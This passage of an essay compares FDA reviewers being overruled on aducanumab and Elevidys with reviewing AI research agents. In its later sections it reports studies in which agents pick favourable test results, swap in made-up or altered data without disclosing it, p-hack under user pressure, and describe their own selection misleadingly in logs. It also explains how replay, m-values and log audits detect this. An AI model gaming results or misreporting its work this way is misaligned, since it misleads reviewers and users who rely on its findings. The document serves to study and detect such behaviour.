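The p-values imply a standard error of about 0.15 points for the high dose in each trial. If the drug had the same effect in both, their results would differ by 0.42 points or more about one time in twenty. Pooling the two trials gives a benefit of about 0.18 points, with a p-value of roughly 0.1. Biogen had designed each trial to detect a difference of 0.5 points.

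### Three reviews of the same data

Staff from the FDA and Biogen spent much of the next year working on the data together. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, found records of 13 meetings between the agency and the company, five of them between July 2019 and July 2020. Congressional investigators counted at least 40 in that same year. An internal FDA review could not determine the number because the agency had kept no clear record. Tristan Massie, the statistical reviewer, was on the FDA attendance list for the first meeting.

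The FDA's reviewers disagreed about what the results meant. Billy Dunn, director of the FDA's neuroscience office, described their positions in his memo on the decision (FDA, 2021).

Kevin Krudys, the clinical reviewer, recommended full approval. He found EMERGE "exceptionally persuasive", because patients on the high dose had also done better on three secondary measures of memory and daily functioning. Study 103, an early trial of the drug, also suggested that the drug worked. He agreed that ENGAGE had failed but thought further analyses explained enough of the failure that it didn't undermine EMERGE's result. For instance, ENGAGE's high-dose group seemed to contain, by chance, too many patients who were declining very fast.

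The clinical pharmacologists also recommended approval. They simulated the trials many times and concluded that a useless drug would almost never produce the whole pattern of results. Emerson objects that their simulations didn't account for the decision to rely on EMERGE, the trial with the better result. Choosing the better of two trials gives a useless drug two chances of a lucky result, so it will reach a p-value of 0.012 or lower about 2.4 percent of the time. Emerson adds that, historically, the FDA looked for a p-value below 0.01 when it relied on a single trial.

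Massie recommended against approval. He considered only the prespecified analyses valid, and these gave one positive trial, EMERGE, and one negative trial, ENGAGE. He thought that neither analyses chosen afterwards nor Study 103, a much smaller trial designed mainly to test safety, could cancel out the negative result. He also questioned the positive one. In EMERGE, 41 percent of patients on the high dose developed swelling or small bleeds in the brain that showed up on scans, compared with 10 percent on placebo, and this could have revealed who was taking the drug.

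Krudys and the pharmacologists looked much harder for reasons ENGAGE had failed than for reasons EMERGE had succeeded. Excluding the roughly 1 percent of patients who declined fastest narrows the gap between the trials from 0.42 points to 0.33. Comparing only patients who received enough high doses breaks the random assignment, as a per-protocol analysis does. Dunn himself called these analyses exploratory and accepted that they left "residual uncertainty".

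### The committee votes and the FDA changes course

The FDA put the case to its outside advisers in November 2020. The main briefing document, which Biogen and the agency had written together, was favourable, and Massie's review was in an appendix. According to Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab*, the agency accepted one positive trial, while its statisticians dissented and called for a new one. Public Citizen (2020), an advocacy group, complained that the FDA's neuroscience office had compromised its independence by working so closely with Biogen. The briefing did not persuade the 11 voting members.

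| Question to the committee | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is EMERGE, viewed by itself, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103 support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects amyloid? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all the data, can EMERGE serve as the primary evidence? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, by a different route called *accelerated approval*. It lets a sponsor show an effect on a *surrogate endpoint*, a marker that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, and test the benefit itself after approval. The surrogate was the reduction in amyloid plaques. At the committee's meeting Dunn had said, in Emerson's transcription, "We're not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy." HHS OIG points out that the FDA never asked the committee to vote on accelerated approval.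 Three committee members resigned in protest.

The dispute was about whether removing plaques helps patients. Few people doubted that the drug removed them. Dunn relied on comparisons between groups. Across the aducanumab trials, doses that removed more plaque generally went with slower decline, except for the high dose in ENGAGE, and trials of similar drugs fitted the pattern. Massie looked at individual patients and found no convincing link between how much plaque they lost and how they fared.

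Both observations can be true. Emerson compares amyloid to the damage chemotherapy does to bone marrow. Drugs that suppress the marrow more may also shrink more tumours, but the patients with the worst suppression may get no benefit. Such a marker shows that a drug is active without showing that it helps.

Dunn acknowledged that rescuing a failed trial by switching to a biomarker was "typically inappropriate", but argued that aducanumab was different because amyloid was central to the disease and one trial had shown a benefit. Peter Stein, who ran the Office of New Drugs, and Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the drug centre, agreed with him. According to Pink Sheet's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*, released documents show that FDA staff worked hard to rebut the committee, partly by citing data on two other antibodies that the agency had not yet approved.

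The drug, sold as Aduhelm, did badly. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year and halved it within months. In December 2021 the European Medicines Agency recommended against approval. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in certain trials. In 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial that was supposed to confirm its benefit.

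Other drugs that clear amyloid have done better. Lecanemab, which Biogen helped develop, won full approval in 2023 after a successful confirmatory trial, and donanemab was approved in 2024. These approvals make Dunn's view of amyloid look more reasonable than it did in 2021. But trials of other drugs can't show whether aducanumab works, and nobody is likely to run another trial of it.

### Was the statistical review wrong?

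The most detailed criticism of Massie's review is *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* (Dickson, Hennessey and colleagues, 2023). All five authors worked at Pentara Corporation, a statistical consultancy in Utah that advises companies on trials in diseases such as Alzheimer's. They had also written to the FDA and its committee about the drug. Using published summaries, without the patient-level data, they concluded that the statistical review was wrong on several key points and had misled the committee.

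Dickson and colleagues' most specific charge is that Massie misread the plan for testing several outcomes. He treated it as a fixed sequence, with the high dose first on the primary endpoint, then the low dose, then the secondary endpoints. The low dose failed (p = 0.09), so on his reading no secondary endpoint could count. On their reading, success with the high dose allowed two tests at once, one for the low dose and one for the high dose on the first secondary endpoint. The high dose could then pass all three secondary endpoints, the first narrowly (p = 0.0493).

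Emerson says that the analysis plan, which was eventually posted, confirms Massie's order. Massie's reading also has a statistical advantage, because running two tests at once, each at the full 5 percent level, allows up to a 10 percent chance of a false claim at that step. But Dickson and colleagues say that the FDA had accepted their version of the plan before the trials, and Dunn's office also counted the secondary endpoints as significant. The plan was meant to settle the order of testing in advance, yet experienced statisticians could still read it in two ways after the results were in, and Emerson lists the poorly specified order among Biogen's own mistakes.

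Dickson and colleagues also objected to treating the four clinical measures as near-duplicates. They combined them with a test that averages the z-scores, which express each result in standard errors:

Z = (average z-score) ÷ √[(1 + ρ(k − 1)) ÷ k]

Here *k* is the number of measures and ρ is the average correlation between them. The more the measures overlap, the less each one adds, so a higher ρ gives a smaller Z. With four measures and ρ set at 0.3, EMERGE has a p-value of 0.0001. Adding ENGAGE raises the p-value to 0.0003.

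Setting the correlation, ρ, at 0.3 was a favourable choice. Dickson and colleagues themselves report correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, and about 0.5 in earlier studies. With ρ at 0.5, the p-value for both trials together rises to around 0.003. That is still strong evidence, and because it includes ENGAGE, it can't be dismissed as the result of picking the better trial. But the team chose this test after seeing the results, and pooling the trials on the endpoint Biogen had named gives a much weaker p-value of about 0.1. A new trial could have used the combined measure as its primary endpoint.

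Their criticism holds up well on other points. Massie suggested that EMERGE might have succeeded because its placebo patients got worse faster. Those patients declined less than Biogen had expected, and 16 comparisons of patients before and after the dose change showed no consistent shift. A p-value also already allows for random differences between placebo groups. More than 40 percent of patients had no score at 18 months, mostly because Biogen stopped the trials, but EMERGE's result held in the planned sensitivity analyses.

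Their answer to the worry about blinding is weaker. They cite an analysis from the committee's briefing document that left out every score recorded after a patient's scan showed swelling or bleeding. If patients had done better because they guessed their treatment, the benefit should have shrunk, but in EMERGE it grew from 0.39 to 0.57 points. However, this analysis cut the number of high-dose patients with a final score from 299 to 172, and the number on placebo only from 288 to 254. ApoE4 carriers were about twice as likely as other patients to have swelling, so the remaining groups were no longer comparable. The people who scored the tests were not told about the scans, but CDR-SB depends partly on an interview with a relative, who may well know that the doctor has suspended the drug.

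The reviewer may have made several mistakes, and committee members repeated some of his arguments when explaining their votes. But his main reason for opposing approval does not depend on those possible mistakes. Dickson and colleagues agree that the trials contradicted each other at the high dose, that the extra analyses explained less than half of the difference, and that Krudys went too far in setting ENGAGE aside. They also noticed that the clinical review responded to the statistical review, which was still marked as a draft and did not seem to respond to the clinical one. Each side would probably have written a better review if it had been required to answer the other's before the committee met.

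### Elevidys

Two years later, another senior official overruled the reviewers of Elevidys, Sarepta Therapeutics' gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. People with this inherited disease, mostly boys, lack a working form of the protein dystrophin, and their muscles are gradually destroyed. Elevidys supplies a gene for a shortened version of the protein.

In Sarepta's first randomised trial, with 41 boys, the therapy did not significantly improve movement after a year. Sarepta also compared treated boys with *external controls*, untreated patients from earlier studies. The FDA's statistical reviewer tested that comparison with data the company already had. According to Pink Sheet's *Sarepta's External Controls Analysis Weakened By Elevidys Placebo Data Comparison*, the boys who had received a placebo in the trial did better than the external controls, though neither group had received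 the therapy.

Suppose the boys on placebo gained one point on a movement scale while the external controls lost one. A gene therapy that did nothing would then look two points better than no treatment. The boys in the trial might have been healthier at the start, had better care, or tried harder in the tests because they hoped they had received the therapy. Whatever the reason, the reviewer could see that the external controls were a poor substitute for a placebo group.

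In June 2023 Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, overruled his staff and granted Sarepta's gene therapy accelerated approval for four- and five-year-olds. The agency's advisers had voted 8 to 6 in favour. He based the approval on a surrogate endpoint, the amount of the shortened protein in the boys' muscles. That October, Sarepta announced that a larger trial, EMBARK, had missed its primary endpoint. The treated boys gained 0.65 points more than the placebo group on a 34-point scale of movement (p = 0.24). Some secondary measures, such as the time boys took to stand up from the floor, looked better. Marks cited them in June 2024 when he overruled his reviewers again and extended the approval to patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk.

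In 2025 two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after treatment. Sarepta paused shipments of the therapy that July, and in November the FDA restricted it to patients who can walk and added its most serious type of warning. The deaths concern safety, so they don't prove that the statisticians were right about efficacy. But they do show the danger of approving a therapy broadly on thin evidence, because it makes sense for a patient to accept a serious risk only if there is good reason to expect a benefit.

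### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA but said the cuts would spare drug reviewers and inspectors. But reviewers depend on other staff, and experienced people also left voluntarily. Janiaud's team had found that the FDA's knowledge of its past decisions was largely in its staff's memories, so each departure makes consistent decisions harder.

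In June 2025 the agency announced a voucher for companies whose products serve national priorities, such as lower prices or manufacturing in the United States. The agency promises voucher holders a decision in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. Companies submit some of the paperwork early, and a team of specialists discusses the application together, which might have helped Krudys and Massie. But reanalysis takes time, particularly when the first results raise new questions. A reviewer with six weeks will probably check the sponsor's main result but have to skip some sensitivity analyses.

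Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who then ran Marks's old centre, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February 2026 that the agency would by default require one pivotal trial with supporting evidence. In practice, the change had largely happened already. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* reports that 69.4 percent of products approved in 2024 relied on a single trial, and that the average number of trials per approval had fallen from 3.41 in 2016 to 1.39.

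If Biogen had run only EMERGE, no second trial of aducanumab would have contradicted it, and the FDA would probably have given the drug full approval. But one trial with all 3,285 patients would probably have failed, since pooling the two trials gives a p-value of about 0.1. A single trial can be as strict a test as two if it is large enough. The danger of a one-trial default is that a sponsor will run one no larger than either of the two it would have run before.

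The FDA has also begun to revise its formal guidance on how much evidence a sponsor needs. In June it issued a new draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which replaces a draft from December 2019 and is open for comment. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) calls the new draft "significantly revised".

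The FDA has helped outside critics by publishing the complete response letters it sends to rejected sponsors, which it used to keep largely confidential. It published more than 200 of them in July 2025, and in September it released another 89 and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them. Companies had often given investors a more favorable account, and a 2015 FDA analysis found that their announcements left out 85 percent of the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy. A letter records only the agency's final position, though, so publication doesn't help reviewers whose superiors approved a drug over their objections.

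### What is left after an overruling

When reviewers are overruled, their written dissent survives best. Although Massie had no power to stop aducanumab's approval, his superiors could not remove his review from the record, and Dunn had to answer it in his own memo. When the FDA released the files, Endpoints News' *'Biased and misleading'* reported that the files made clear why the agency's statisticians had dissented. Insurers and foreign regulators could read both sides before making their own decisions. Outside reviewers of AI research also lack the power to block anything, but they could still publish dissents.

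The record includes only what people wrote down, so MacGregor and colleagues could count only documented disagreements. They too worried about what the FDA's merged reviews might leave out. HHS OIG found no minutes or summary for 24 percent of the 152 meetings it identified between the FDA and the sponsors of 24 drugs. A reader can therefore know what the reviewers concluded without knowing what the company told their superiors.

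In principle, only follow-up trials can settle who was right, but they are the weakest of the three safeguards. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to hydroxyprogesterone caproate, a drug to prevent premature birth, after its statistical reviewer agreed to leave most of their remaining doubts to a later trial. That trial failed in 2019. The sponsor refused to withdraw the drug and demanded a hearing, and the FDA did not remove the drug from the market until April 2023.

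Eteplirsen, an earlier Sarepta drug for Duchenne, has been on sale since 2016, when Woodcock approved it over the review team's objections. The FDA commissioner upheld her decision after a formal dispute. The drug's confirmatory trial was due in 2021 but still had no result when the inspector general reported in January 2025. By then the FDA had approved three similar drugs based on the same surrogate endpoint. A clinical reviewer for one of them thought the evidence was unclear but felt bound by the earlier approvals. Overruling reviewers on one drug can therefore lower the standard for the next before anyone knows whether the first one works.

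Congress tried to fix part of this in December 2022. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and it has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug whose trial fails. The inspector general asked the FDA to define which applications must go to its new internal council on accelerated approvals, but the agency declined.

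## Do research agents select favourable results, and can a reviewer detect it?

An AI research agent can run hundreds of analyses in an afternoon and report the most favourable result, searching much faster than InterMune's staff did. Three studies have tested whether agents do this and how an outsider might detect it, and one of the methods they tried has no equivalent in drug review.

### An invented task for two AI systems

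In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults. Both systems can carry a machine-learning project from the first idea to a finished paper. Each had to train a program to sort strings of coloured shapes into "accept" and "reject" by a hidden rule, such as that the number of squares must be even. Luo and colleagues invented the task so that it could not have been in any model's training data.

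One fault is choosing easy benchmarks, the standard datasets on which researchers compare methods. Luo and colleagues offered the systems 20 datasets of graded difficulty, under scrambled names, and asked them to pick four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82 percent of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 at first chose evenly across the five levels of difficulty, but when the list also showed the best previous score on each dataset, the easiest level rose from 18 to 47 percent of its choices.

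To look for cheating on the test data, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20 or 30 percent of the test examples, so an honest program could score only about 80 or 70 percent. Neither system had looked at the answers, but The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97 percent or more in four of its 20 runs, after replacing the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs. Some of the finished papers did not mention the change, so a reader would have assumed the scores came from the supplied data.

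Luo and colleagues also let the systems choose between two equally valid measures of accuracy, one of which they had arranged to come out several points lower. Neither system systematically reported the higher one. Agent Laboratory reported only the measure that gave extra weight to varied shapes in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, including the ten where it gave the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both, but in many runs it used a measure of its own instead.

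The fourth fault, post hoc selection, most resembles what drug sponsors do. Machine-learning researchers usually split their data into three parts. They train a program on the first, use the second, the validation set, to choose between versions, and keep the third, the test set, for a final measurement. This should be a *held-out test*, which nobody can see or tune against while working. Both systems run several experiments, score them, and carry the best one forward. Luo and colleagues took five finished experiments from each of 20 projects and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. A system that ignored the test set would have made the same choices as before.

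| Experiment the system chose | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation, original test scores | 78.5% | 82% |
| Best on training and validation, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation, original test scores | 1% | 0% |
| Worst on training and validation, reversed test scores | 10% | 49% |

Choosing a method by its test score makes it look better than it is. Suppose an agent tries 20 equally good programs on a test set of 1,000 examples, and each would get 70 percent right in the long run. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score almost 73 percent on average, by luck alone. Nobody had asked either system to exaggerate, but their developers had let the scoring step see the test results. Hiding those results until the end would remove the problem.

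### Run logs as the counterpart of patient-level data

A reader of the finished paper sees one experiment with a good test score. The other experiments appear only in the *run log*, the full record of what the agent did, including discarded attempts. Whoever writes a summary chooses what to leave out, so a reviewer of AI research needs the run log, just as a statistical reviewer needs the data for each patient. A complete log is in one respect more useful than trial data, because it contains every analysis the agent ran.

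Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help a reviewer detect faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and used a separate language model to identify which ones did. The model was given either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
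| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80% |
| Misused measures | 49% | 73.5% |
| Post hoc selection | 53.5% | 70% |
| All four | 51% | 74% |

Guessing would have been right half the time, so the paper alone was almost useless for this purpose. With the logs and code, the auditor flagged 78 percent of the faulty projects, but also 30 percent of the sound ones. These false flags would be a serious problem if faults were less common than in the experiment. If 100 of 1,000 projects were faulty, the auditor would flag 78 of them and 270 sound ones, so fewer than one in four flags would be right. A flag is a reason for a person to look more closely, as unusual results from one hospital are in a drug trial.

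The true accuracy today could be higher or lower. The auditor was a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from May 2025, and current models would presumably do better. But leaked test data and misused measures were so rare that Luo and colleagues had to plant examples by hand, and planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. For the leaked data, they also edited the logs to match the altered code. A developer could do the same to hide a fault, so a reviewer would need some assurance that the log is complete. FDA inspectors get similar assurance by comparing a sponsor's data with the hospital's own records.

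### Same data, different beliefs

An agent can also reach a slanted conclusion without doing anything a reviewer would call an error. For each of four questions, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents the same data but different prior beliefs. The questions were whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, coffee affects health, social media affects teenagers' mental health, and the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight.

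Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its instructions included a short paragraph stating a belief, for example that immigration weakens support for welfare, and a request to analyse the data rigorously. They did not ask for a particular result. The agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds, seeing its earlier results each time, and chose one model to report. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents for each of two opposing beliefs on each question, 160 in all.

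On all four questions, the agents tended to report results that favoured the beliefs they had started with. In the immigration study, which used surveys of about 152,000 people, agents with an anti-immigration belief tended to report that immigration reduced support for welfare, while those with a pro-immigration belief tended to report the opposite. The two groups' average estimates of how much each additional percentage point of immigrants in the population changed support differed by 2.0 percentage points. Human research teams with opposing views had differed by 2.8 points on the same data. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real relationship, the agents still differed by 0.8 points.

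In the logs, agents with opposite beliefs got almost the same results in the first round, and the gap widened as they decided what to try next. One important choice was whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or by the number arriving. The first measure usually gave negative results, the second gave positive ones more often, and the pro-immigration agents were more likely to use the second. Two agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical negative estimates from a simple model. The anti-immigration agent took the estimate as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and planned further adjustments. Agents also tended to pick a final analysis whose result suited their belief better than the average result of their last round.

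Reading the reports would not have revealed this. Miao and colleagues gave a summary of each chosen analysis to an AI reviewer, which found no major methodological error in 86 percent of them. They also asked people with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field to judge 40 of the analyses, and a majority of these reviewers passed 31. The reviewers often disagreed, but they passed analyses from both sides of each question. They were judging whether each chosen analysis was defensible, and most were. To ask why the agent had preferred that analysis, they would have needed to see the other 99 models.

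Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a reported result is among all the defensible analyses of the same data. For the immigration question, they collected 4,392 analyses that had passed the AI review, from agents with either belief or none. A reported result's *m-value* is twice the share of these analyses that gave a result at least as extreme in the same direction. If 2 percent were at least as negative as the reported result, its m-value would be 0.04. If researchers did not favour extreme analyses, about 5 percent of results should have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5 percent of the human teams' results did. Collecting the analyses cost about $100, which is little for such a thorough sensitivity analysis.

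A result with a low m-value may still be right, because the unusual analysis may be the best one. The m-value also depends on the agents' initial beliefs. Adding agents with extreme views would produce more extreme analyses, which would make an extreme claim look more ordinary.

The effect of assigned beliefs may be disappearing in newer models. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, repeated the immigration experiment with the same instructions and a corrected version of the data. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they got much the same result as Miao and colleagues. With two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, no agent assigned a pro- or anti-immigration belief reported a significant effect that supported that belief.

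### A trial in which nothing worked

GPT-6-Luna ignored the beliefs it was given, but it readily selected results when a user wanted a strong one. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an imaginary programme to help people find work. Each trial had 2,000 participants, half of whom got the programme, and recorded nine outcomes, such as employment, debt and psychological distress, after six months and again after a year. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The researchers asked the agent for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. They encouraged it to explore the data, but also to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

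| Model | Trials in which it reported a p-value of 0.05 or less |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

If the outcomes were unrelated, testing all 18 combinations of outcome and date at the 5 percent level would have produced at least one false positive in about 60 percent of the trials. The higher rates must have come from a wider search, and the agents were free to restrict the sample and change the statistical model. The agents were also under pressure to find something, and a neutral question might produce far fewer false positives. But a company that wants good news about its own research could easily write a request that puts agents under the same pressure.

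GPT-6.1-Sol and the two Claude models corrected nearly all of their significant findings for multiplicity somewhere in their reports, typically counting more than 300 tests. GPT-6-Luna did so for 58 percent. But none of the agents ever gave the corrected p-value as the headline result, and at most a quarter of the reports on significant findings mentioned it in the opening. Someone reading the full report would often have found the warning, but would usually have missed it by reading only the summary.

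The corrections were also unreliable. In a separate study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests, and correcting for them raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When it analysed random subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. Nobody could say how many tests to correct for, as happens when a drug sponsor has not listed its tests in advance.

### Resetting the agent

A statistical reviewer looking at InterMune's subgroup would have wanted to know what its staff would have reported if different patients had died, but had no way to find out. The staff could not forget the results they had seen, and nobody could give them the results of a few hundred slightly different trials and see which subgroup they chose each time. A reviewer can run this test on an AI agent, because the agent can start again from the same files and instructions with no memory of its earlier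 work.

Gunsilius and colleagues call this *replay*. Unlike an ordinary reanalysis, which repeats only the calculation, replay also repeats the choice of what to calculate.

1. The agent analyses the full data and reports one analysis, with its p-value and the code that produced it.
2. The reviewer draws many random subsamples from the data, each containing, for example, a tenth of the participants.
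3. The reviewer runs the agent's code on each subsample. If the p-value is no larger than the one the agent originally reported, the subsample is favourable to the analysis. Otherwise it is unfavourable.
4. The reviewer resets the agent, gives it one of the subsamples with the original instructions, and lets it choose an analysis from scratch. The reviewer repeats this for many favourable and many unfavourable subsamples.
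5. After each run, the agent states which statistical model it used and which hypothesis it tested, and then judges whether they match the original analysis. The reviewer counts the matches in each group.

If *a* is the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent chooses the original analysis again, and *b* is the share of unfavourable ones, the corrected p-value is

*p* × *a* ÷ [*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*].

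Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.02, and on replay it chooses the same analysis in 30 of 100 favourable subsamples and 10 of 100 unfavourable ones. In 10,000 datasets with no real effect, about 200 would give this analysis a p-value of 0.02 or less, and the agent would report it in 30 percent of those, or 60. It would also report it in 10 percent of the other 9,800, or 980. Of these 1,040 reports, 60, or 5.8 percent, would have a p-value as low as 0.02. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.058, and the finding is no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

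| Chosen again, favourable subsamples | Chosen again, unfavourable subsamples | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.020 |
| 15 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.030 |
| 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.058 |
| 30 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 0.38 |

How much a reported result should be discounted depends on how likely the agent was to choose that analysis whatever the result, so the reviewer doesn't have to count the tests. The result keeps its full weight as evidence if the agent would have chosen the analysis anyway, however many others it looked at, and loses almost all of that weight if the agent would rarely have chosen the analysis without a favourable result.

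Gunsilius and colleagues tried replay on the immigration surveys, with a request from an imaginary pro-immigration think tank that wanted to "lead with the most compelling finding". GPT-6-Luna ran the same analysis on six attitudes to welfare. It chose the one about government responsibility for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate", although the think tank would have wanted the opposite result. On replay, the agent chose this analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. Accounting for this difference raised the p-value from 0.0123 to 0.030, which was still significant.

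In its log, the agent had described its look at the other attitudes as a "breadth check" and denied that the results were driving its decisions. A reviewer who relied on that description would have missed the selection. The m-value of 0.23 would not have revealed it either, because it showed only that the result was quite ordinary among the analyses that agents tried, not whether this agent had picked it for its p-value.

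### How well replay works

In the simulated job trials, where every significant finding was false, replay cut GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98 percent to 5.1 percent. Gunsilius and colleagues also took data from three published economics experiments and either shuffled the treatment or invented one. In these datasets, the rate fell from 97 percent to 5.9 percent, though with only 34 datasets from each experiment, the rates for individual experiments ranged from zero to 8.8 percent.

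Some of this success came from counting findings as not significant when replay could not correct them. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, the agent never chose its original analysis again in any of 640 reruns, so replay could not correct the result. Gunsilius and colleagues count such a finding as not significant. That is a sensible default for a reviewer, but it will sometimes discard a real effect.

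To see how many real effects replay would miss, they ran more simulations in which the programme did raise employment after a year.

| True rise in employment | Detected by a prespecified test | Detected by the agent, after replay |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 percentage points | 79% | 49% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99% | 88% |

A researcher who already knows what to test is therefore better off committing to it beforehand. Replay is more useful when the agent had good reason to explore or when nobody thought to write a plan.

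### What replay takes for granted

Replay corrects only for the agent's own choices. Someone must have fixed the instructions before seeing the data and then left the agent alone. If a researcher reads the first results and asks the agent to try again, the researcher is selecting too, and a reviewer can't rerun the researcher's choices as if the researcher hadn't seen those results. The reviewer also needs the same model with the same tools, so replay becomes impossible once a developer has retired the model and kept no working copy.

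The method also requires the agent to favour good-looking results at least as strongly on the subsamples as on the full dataset. Otherwise the correction will be too small, and more reruns would not fix that. The agent must also choose the original analysis reasonably often, which is unlikely if the user only asked it to find something interesting. The observations, or the groups in which the reviewer samples them, must be independent of one another, which rules out many datasets that follow one thing over time.

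The agents should not be able to tell that they are in a replay. In early experiments, they noticed that the documented sample size did not match the data and spent time trying to explain the difference. Gunsilius and colleagues then changed the documentation for each subsample. They also avoided the usual method of drawing observations with replacement, because an agent might notice the duplicate records.

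Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the code works, that the agent describes its analysis truthfully, and that it correctly judges whether two analyses match. They call this "trust your agent", and it is their assumption furthest from drug review, where a regulator asks for patient-level data because it does not trust a sponsor this far. For the minimum-wage study they had a stronger model check the matches, and a reviewer could do the same for every study. But the method fails if an agent invents data, as The AI Scientist v2 sometimes did, so the reviewer still has to examine the logs and code first.

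Replay needs a lot of computing. Gunsilius and colleagues used between 240 and 3,000 reruns for each finding. Miao and colleagues' runs cost about $1.68 each, and at that price checking one finding would cost roughly $400 to $5,000. That is cheap, but the agents were analysing existing data. If an agent's experiment involved training an AI model for several days, most reviewers could not repeat it hundreds of times.

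### An agent that did not select

The minimum-wage study used a famous survey of 410 fast-food restaurants, conducted before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992. Gunsilius and colleagues asked the agent for the "most statistically compelling finding" it could justify. GPT-6-Luna reported that the increase had raised employment, with a p-value of 0.025. When rerun, it chose this analysis in 12.6 percent of favourable subsamples and 7.2 percent of unfavourable ones. Correcting for this selectivity raised the p-value to 0.043. Allowing for the limited number of reruns, the corrected value could be as high as 0.052, so the finding narrowly failed their test.

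The agents' choice of staffing measure followed the same pattern. They could count full-time staff, all staff, or several mixtures of the two, and they picked each measure at least twice as often when it gave the lowest p-value as when it did not. An AI reviewer still judged 98.5 percent of their analyses methodologically sound.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, was no more likely to choose an analysis when the result looked favourable, so its p-value needed no correction. In its run on the full data, it wrote that picking the smallest p-value from about 30 would overstate the evidence. The model named the original paper in 19 percent of its logs, so it may have remembered the survey, but Gunsilius and colleagues still found no significant sign of selection when they disguised the data.

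The same model had reported false positives in 74 percent of the simulated job trials. A reviewer therefore can't test a model once and trust its later findings, and published results about older models are an even weaker guide. Gunsilius and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Owen Queen and James Zou, one of Miao's co-authors, which found that most findings about language models disappear or weaken within 15 months. Luo and colleagues' results are already about 15 months old. Replaying the finding in question avoids this problem because it tests the agent that produced the finding, using the same data.

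## Can AI research commit to its outcomes in advance?

A developer that already knows what it wants to show would do better to commit to a plan in advance, as a drug sponsor does, because replay misses some real effects that a prespecified test would detect. Researchers have begun to work out what such a plan should contain, and Anthropic has published two experiments that could be used to try the idea.

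### What the plan would fix

*Preregistration* means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, adapts it to experiments in which AI models replace human participants, for instance in economic games. Most of her template would also suit experiments that research agents run on other AI models. The table lists its main entries.

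| Entry | What the developer commits to | What it could otherwise do later |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Exact versions, settings and dates of access | Switch to a version that gives a better result |
| Prompts | The full text of every instruction | Reword the instructions until the effect appears |
| Tasks | A list of tasks, or a rule for drawing them | Drop the tasks on which the method fails |
| Scoring | The main measure, and the program or AI model that grades the answers | Pick the most generous measure or grader |
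| Exclusions | How to treat refusals, crashes and garbled answers | Retry only the failures |
| Number of runs | How many, and how to combine them | Stop when ahead, or report the best run |
| History | A record of the prompts and models tried beforehand | Present the end of a search as a first attempt |

A name such as "GPT-4" is too vague for a plan, because a company can change the model behind the name. The plan also has to include the exact prompts, since small changes in wording can greatly change a model's answers.

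The number of runs matters because training the same model twice rarely gives the same score. If a method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will be about 3 points above the method's true average. A developer that has promised to report the average of ten runs can't gain those 3 points by reporting only its best run.

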